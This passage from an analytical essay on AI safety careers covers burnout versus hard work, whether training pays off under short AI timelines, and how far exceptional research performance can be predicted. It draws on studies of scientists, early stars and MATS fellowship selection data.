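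People who try and fail can also be badly harmed. One person quit a job in 2017 to study machine learning, after checking the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. A year later, the person had no offers from AI safety organisations and was burned out. *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes burnout among the Bay Area's rationalists, many of whom worry about AI, but its evidence that the problem is bad is secondhand, and it doesn't establish whether burnout is worse there than elsewhere. The harm is real, but these accounts don't show how common it is.

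Karnofsky's advice is "Jog, don't sprint." He thinks people should find a suitable job and work about as hard as they would at any other, even if the fate of humanity is at stake. In his view, the difference between achieving nothing and doing enormous good comes from choosing the right job, being good at it and having good judgment. He says he has seen people harm their mental health, open-mindedness and decisions by trying to go all in.

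Beard wants people who work on AI to be "fighting like hell", but he too says that burnout is horrible, that an hour of practice a day for a year beats a couple of frantic weekends, and that some readers need the opposite advice. He writes that for every Huang there are a thousand failed founders who wrecked their marriages and wasted their best years.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard people can work before it backfires, which varies from person to person. Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 has to keep it up for two-thirds as long to get as much done if the extra hours are as productive as the others, and for longer if they are less productive. Karnofsky's advice looks safer for research careers that may last decades, while Beard's is more plausible for a short project with a deadline.

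### Too little time to compound

Compounding takes time. Even at 8% a year, a rate that would raise output fivefold over a career, three years of growth would add only about 26%.

Some forecasts leave little more time than that. Commenters on the blog Astral Codex Ten debated one that gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough by 2027 to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Employers may take longer to adopt such systems. One commenter combined the forecast with its estimate for adoption and calculated a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030. People's skills may therefore stay useful for some time after AI could in principle replace them.

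Training that takes *s* of the *T* remaining years is worth the delay only if it raises productivity by more than *s*/(*T* − *s*). For a year of training, that threshold is about 11% if ten years remain, 25% if five remain, 50% if three remain, and 100% if two remain.

But nobody knows how many years remain. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it is two and a 75% chance that it is ten, and that a year of training makes someone 30% more productive. If she trains first, she can expect to do 9.1 years' worth of work, compared with 8 if she starts at once. Training first is better here because most of her expected working time is in the longer scenario. If work in the two-year scenario matters ten times as much, perhaps because so few people would have time to contribute, starting at once is slightly better, at 12.5 against 12.0. A substantial chance of very short timelines is therefore not enough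 to rule out training first, because the choice also depends on how much more valuable work would be if timelines were short.

Karnofsky thinks it is better to build skills outside AI than to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit. But when he wrote that, he saw a somewhat more than 10% chance that AI that could automate scientific progress would arrive within about 15 years. His advice may not suit someone who expects it in three years. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel they can't stand around writing papers.

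Short programmes reduce the conflict between building skills and starting work now. The research phase of the MATS programme in summer 2025 lasted ten weeks, and a productivity gain of about 7% would make up for that delay even if only three years remained. Fellows can also contribute while they learn. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from it. The choice of skills also matters. 80,000 Hours thinks AI progress will probably make social and entrepreneurial skills more valuable because they are hard to automate.

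Short timelines also change what employers should do. In a discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety*, one contributor was glad that organisations could hire only the top 1% of applicants, but argued that a field that needs to grow quickly should consider other approaches. Organisations could recruit jointly, keep lists of candidates who have passed a first assessment, and offer easier ways to test whether someone suits the work. If only a few years remain, a capable person who can start now may contribute more than an exceptional person who takes two years to find.

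## Can exceptional performance be predicted?

Spending two years looking for an exceptional person makes sense only if someone can recognise her before she has done anything exceptional. Likewise, unequal results give a person a reason to aim high only if she can estimate her chance of a top result or do something to raise it.

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel of Coefficient Giving and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours distinguish ex-post from ex-ante performance. Ex-post performance is what people turn out to have achieved, including through luck, and ex-ante performance is what someone could have predicted beforehand. Daniel and Todd call their work a "shallow literature review" and suggest extra checks for anyone who wants to rely heavily on one of its numbers.

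### How unequal results are

Looking back, the inequality depends enormously on the kind of work and on what one measures.

| Measure | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Market value of Y Combinator companies | over 80% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list | 46% |
| Citations, scientists with long careers | 7.2% |
| Papers, scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Output in medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
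| Output in low-complexity jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because each covers a different group. The bestseller figure excludes authors with fewer than six weeks on the list. The scientists are physicists who kept publishing for at least 20 years, so that row excludes the many people who left research early.

The number of papers per scientist is heavy-tailed by the usual mathematical definition and a cook's output isn't, but the top 1% produce nearly the same share of the total in both groups. For similar reasons, one reader of the review objected to treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property.

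Suppose that people's output follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that this curve has standard deviation *s*. The top 1% then produce a share of the total equal to Φ(*s* − 2.326), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.326 standard deviations above the mean. Weighting people by what they produce moves the curve up by *s* standard deviations, so more of it lies beyond that point. The distribution is heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense for any *s* above zero, but the top 1% produce about 1.3% of the total if *s* is 0.1, 9% if it is 1 and 37% if it is 2.

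This weakens the common argument that results must be very unequal because abilities multiply. The same reader calculated that if results were the product of two abilities, each varying as much as IQ scores, the top 1% would account for only 1.6% of the total. Raising *s* to 1 would take about 45 such independent abilities.

### From past results to predictions

The formula also shows how much of the inequality a recruiter could use. When *s* = 2, the 1% who end up producing the most account for 37% of total output. The variance of log output is then 2² = 4, so if a recruiter can predict a quarter of it, the predictable part has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the unpredictable part is independent of the predictable part, it multiplies everyone's expected output by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged. The 1% picked in advance would therefore produce about 9%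 of expected output.

| Variance predictable in advance | Share of the 1% picked, *s* = 1 | Share of the 1% picked, *s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18% |
| All | 9.2% | 37% |

These numbers are hypothetical. Predicting a quarter of the variance takes a correlation of 0.5, which would be good for a single test. Two meta-analyses put the correlation between intelligence and performance in typical jobs at 0.51 and 0.22, depending on the statistical corrections they used.

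Nine times the average is still easily enough to justify careful hiring, but quoting the 37% as the benefit of picking the best people in advance overstates that benefit fourfold.

Todd applies the idea to career choice in *How much do people differ in productivity?*, his summary of the review for 80,000 Hours. He writes that in a field where performance is heavy-tailed and partly predictable, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make someone's expected output several times higher. That seems too strong for most fields. With a predictable *s* of 1, going from the 80th to the 95th percentile multiplies expected output by 2.2. Among the long-career scientists, even actual citations are only about 1.5 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 80th.

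Todd also suggests that people who can't tell whether a distribution is heavy-tailed should assume that it is. The full review says, more cautiously, that uncertainty should move people only part of the way toward that assumption. For example, someone who sees a 10% chance that the people she picks will produce 37% of the total, and a 90% chance that they will produce 3%, should expect them to produce about 6%.

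### Predicting scientists' careers

Daniel and Todd's best evidence that unequal performance can be predicted comes from science. Among competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, each extra point scored out of 42 is associated with 2.6% more mathematics publications and 4.5% more citations later in life. A gold medallist is roughly a hundred times as likely to win the Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten programme.

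That is impressive for an exam people sit as teenagers, but the resulting predictions aren't very unequal. An extra 4.5% per point compounds to only about a sixfold difference in predicted citations between a score of zero and a perfect score, and almost no gold medallists will win a Fields Medal.

The other evidence is a 2016 model of physicists' careers by Sinatra and colleagues. It treats a paper's citations as the product of a factor *Q*, fixed for each scientist, and a luck factor, drawn afresh for each paper. Luck varies much more than *Q*. A paper at the 99.9th percentile for luck gets about 20 times as many citations as one with median luck, while a scientist at the 99.9th percentile for *Q* can expect only about four times as many per paper as the median scientist.

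If so, Beard's ratio for papers mostly reflects luck. But luck averages out over a long career, so whole careers are more predictable than single papers. In this model, the tail isn't very heavy, since the actual top 1% of scientists receive 7.2% of all citations. It is still fairly predictable in principle, because someone who knew every scientist's *Q* and future number of papers could pick a 1% who would receive roughly 6%.

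In practice, estimating *Q* takes a long time. Estimates from a scientist's first six years of papers predict Nobel Prizes better than her total citations do, but the model counts citations ten years after publication, so a six-year estimate isn't available until year 16. Even an estimate from her first 20 papers can be badly wrong. For about 40% of scientists who went on to write more than 70 papers, the predicted h-index was off by more than two standard deviations. (A scientist has an h-index of 30 if 30 of her papers have at least 30 citations each.)

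Forecasts for people at the start of their careers are worse. An h-index can't fall, so it is easy to predict a high one for someone who already has one. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of forecasting research, describes a test in which researchers predicted the increase in the h-index instead, and accuracy dropped sharply. The review concludes that such forecasts are almost entirely unreliable for early-career researchers, the group that career advisers mostly deal with.

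It is also unclear whether *Q* measures ability. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) found a correlation of only 0.19 between *Q* and winning a Nobel Prize, and concluded that any ability behind a high *Q* is more likely a talent for marketing. The low correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlations with rare events are always low. If the prize went to exactly the top 1% on a bell-shaped measure, the correlation would still be only about 0.27. But a scientist who is good at promoting her work would have a high *Q* in this model, regardless of the work's quality.

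Daniel and Todd said the review had probably made them "a little less confident" that highly heavy-tailed ex-ante performance is widespread. They also said that common arguments for it are often too quick. They still guessed that it is common in complex work whose results can scale, such as research or leading an organisation, though they said this guess relied more on their general impressions of the world than on the studies they had read.

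### Skill, markets and luck

Several mechanisms can produce the same lopsided results, and they lead to different advice. In some work, a single mistake makes the whole project fail. If a project has 20 steps, someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of such projects, while someone who gets each right 95% of the time will finish only 36%. Small differences in skill then matter a lot, so it makes sense to train hard and hire carefully.

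In a winner-takes-most market, small differences in quality also lead to large differences in reward, but not necessarily to large differences in how much good people do. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author on it. A commenter on the review suspected that those authors and their marketing teams were only slightly better than their rivals. Citations may work similarly, since researchers often cite whichever paper is already best known. If the second-best paper would have served its readers almost as well, writing the best one does much less good than one would infer from the citation counts.

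Early success can also bring later success without any difference in ability. In a study by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, applicants who narrowly won a research grant later received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly lost. The two groups were almost certainly similar when they applied. Where advantage accumulates like this, an early break is worth pursuing, but a strong track record overstates a person's ability.

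In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tried to separate this kind of momentum from lasting differences between people. They studied programmers who publish open-source packages and measured each package's impact by how many other packages came to depend on it. They checked whether two packages by the same person still had similar impact when that person had published many others in between. The similarity suggests momentum if it fades as the gap grows, and something lasting about the person if it doesn't.

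In the main analysis, of about 14,000 careers, a lasting personal factor explained about a quarter of the variance in log impact, which happens to be the share assumed in the illustration. The factor accounted for only about 19% of the persistence from one work to the next, and momentum accounted for the rest. Excluding years without direct data raised the 19% to 100% in one half of the sample and 35% in the other, so this split is fragile. The lasting factor also includes visibility and position on the platform, so the part due to skill is smaller.

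The timing of each programmer's biggest success was close to random, though slightly more likely to fall among their early works. This supports Graham's advice to make several attempts, since each new work has a similar chance of being the biggest success. It also suggests judging people by their consistency across many works rather than by their best one. The study found no change in this pattern after the release of ChatGPT, but it could have detected only a large one.

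### Early stars

Recruiters often use early success to predict what someone will achieve later. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on 34,839 elite adults, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. They found that the top young performers and the top adults in a field are nearly 90% different people.

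Junior success predicts adult success better than that figure suggests. Suppose 100 athletes compete internationally as juniors. About 18 of them will do so as adults, making up 28% of about 64 adult competitors. The two groups contain 146 people, of whom only 18, or 12%, belong to both. Yet the odds of reaching senior international championships are about 49 times as high for athletes who reached junior ones as for all other athletes. Most adult stars still come from the others, because more than 99% of young athletes never compete internationally.

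Early success is therefore a good reason to back someone, and a fellowship with 100 places can reasonably favour people who already stand out. But if a field selected this way at every stage, it would miss most of its future best people, so a lack of early success is a poor reason to rule someone out.

Güllich and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that among elite adults the very best tended to do worse early on than the others. Nobel laureates had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. Chess players who reached the world's top three had been rated 62 points lower at age 14 than those who peaked between fourth and tenth, though that comparison covers only 24 players. The very best had also spent more time on other disciplines. These findings might seem to support a slow and varied start.

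Michel Nivard argued that selection alone could produce this pattern, in a reply quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025). A scientist with a weak early record gets onto a list of laureates and nominees only if her later work is outstanding, while one with a strong early record may get there with later work that is very good. Within the list, scientists with weaker starts will then tend to have better later work, even if a strong start helps everyone. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on expertise research, found such distortions in simulations and in data on chess and athletics. The pattern is therefore weak support for starting slowly, although the objection doesn't affect the finding that most adult stars weren't early ones.

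### AI safety researchers

There is very little direct evidence from AI safety. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how unequally impact, or even citations, are distributed among its researchers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that 446 fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. That is about 17 citations per fellow, but the average doesn't show whether a few people earned most of them.

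MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared fellows' applications with the ratings mentors gave them during the programme. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in ratings in three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows analysed in each. Regressions on so few people tend to make predictions look more accurate than they are, and no feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. MATS thinks it can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork."

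In its overview of the same project, MATS (2026) found that applicants who scored high on a coding test were more likely to get in, but that mentors didn't rate them any higher afterwards. MATS now recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. Similarly, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that nothing they measured about applicants to programmes that train doctors as researchers predicted how well they performed there.

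These results don't show that selection is useless, because mentors rate only the few applicants who get into MATS. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Similarly, height would probably be a poor guide to who plays best within a professional basketball team, because everyone on it is tall, but it still helps people get onto the team. But *Why the tails come apart* points out that thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player and don't play in the league. A Canadian programme that assesses inventions was also better at ruling out failures than at picking successes. None of the inventions it rated lowest succeeded commercially, but only 55% of those it rated highest did.

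Mentors' ratings also can't show whether a few fellows are far better than the rest. The average is between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, so even a perfect score is less than 1.4 times the average. Publication counts have no such ceiling, but MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* predicted only whether fellows published anything at all. Given one fellow who later published and one who didn't, its models rated the first as more likely to publish 72–78% of the time. MATS tested the models on the same small groups it had used to build them, so they would probably do worse on new applicants.

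Fellows' later success is an imperfect test of how well MATS selects them, because getting into MATS helps people succeed. When MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than most alumni, but their answers suggest that credentials and contacts matter about as much as training. Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place, as the grant study did, would help show how much of the fellows' success MATS had predicted and how much it had caused.
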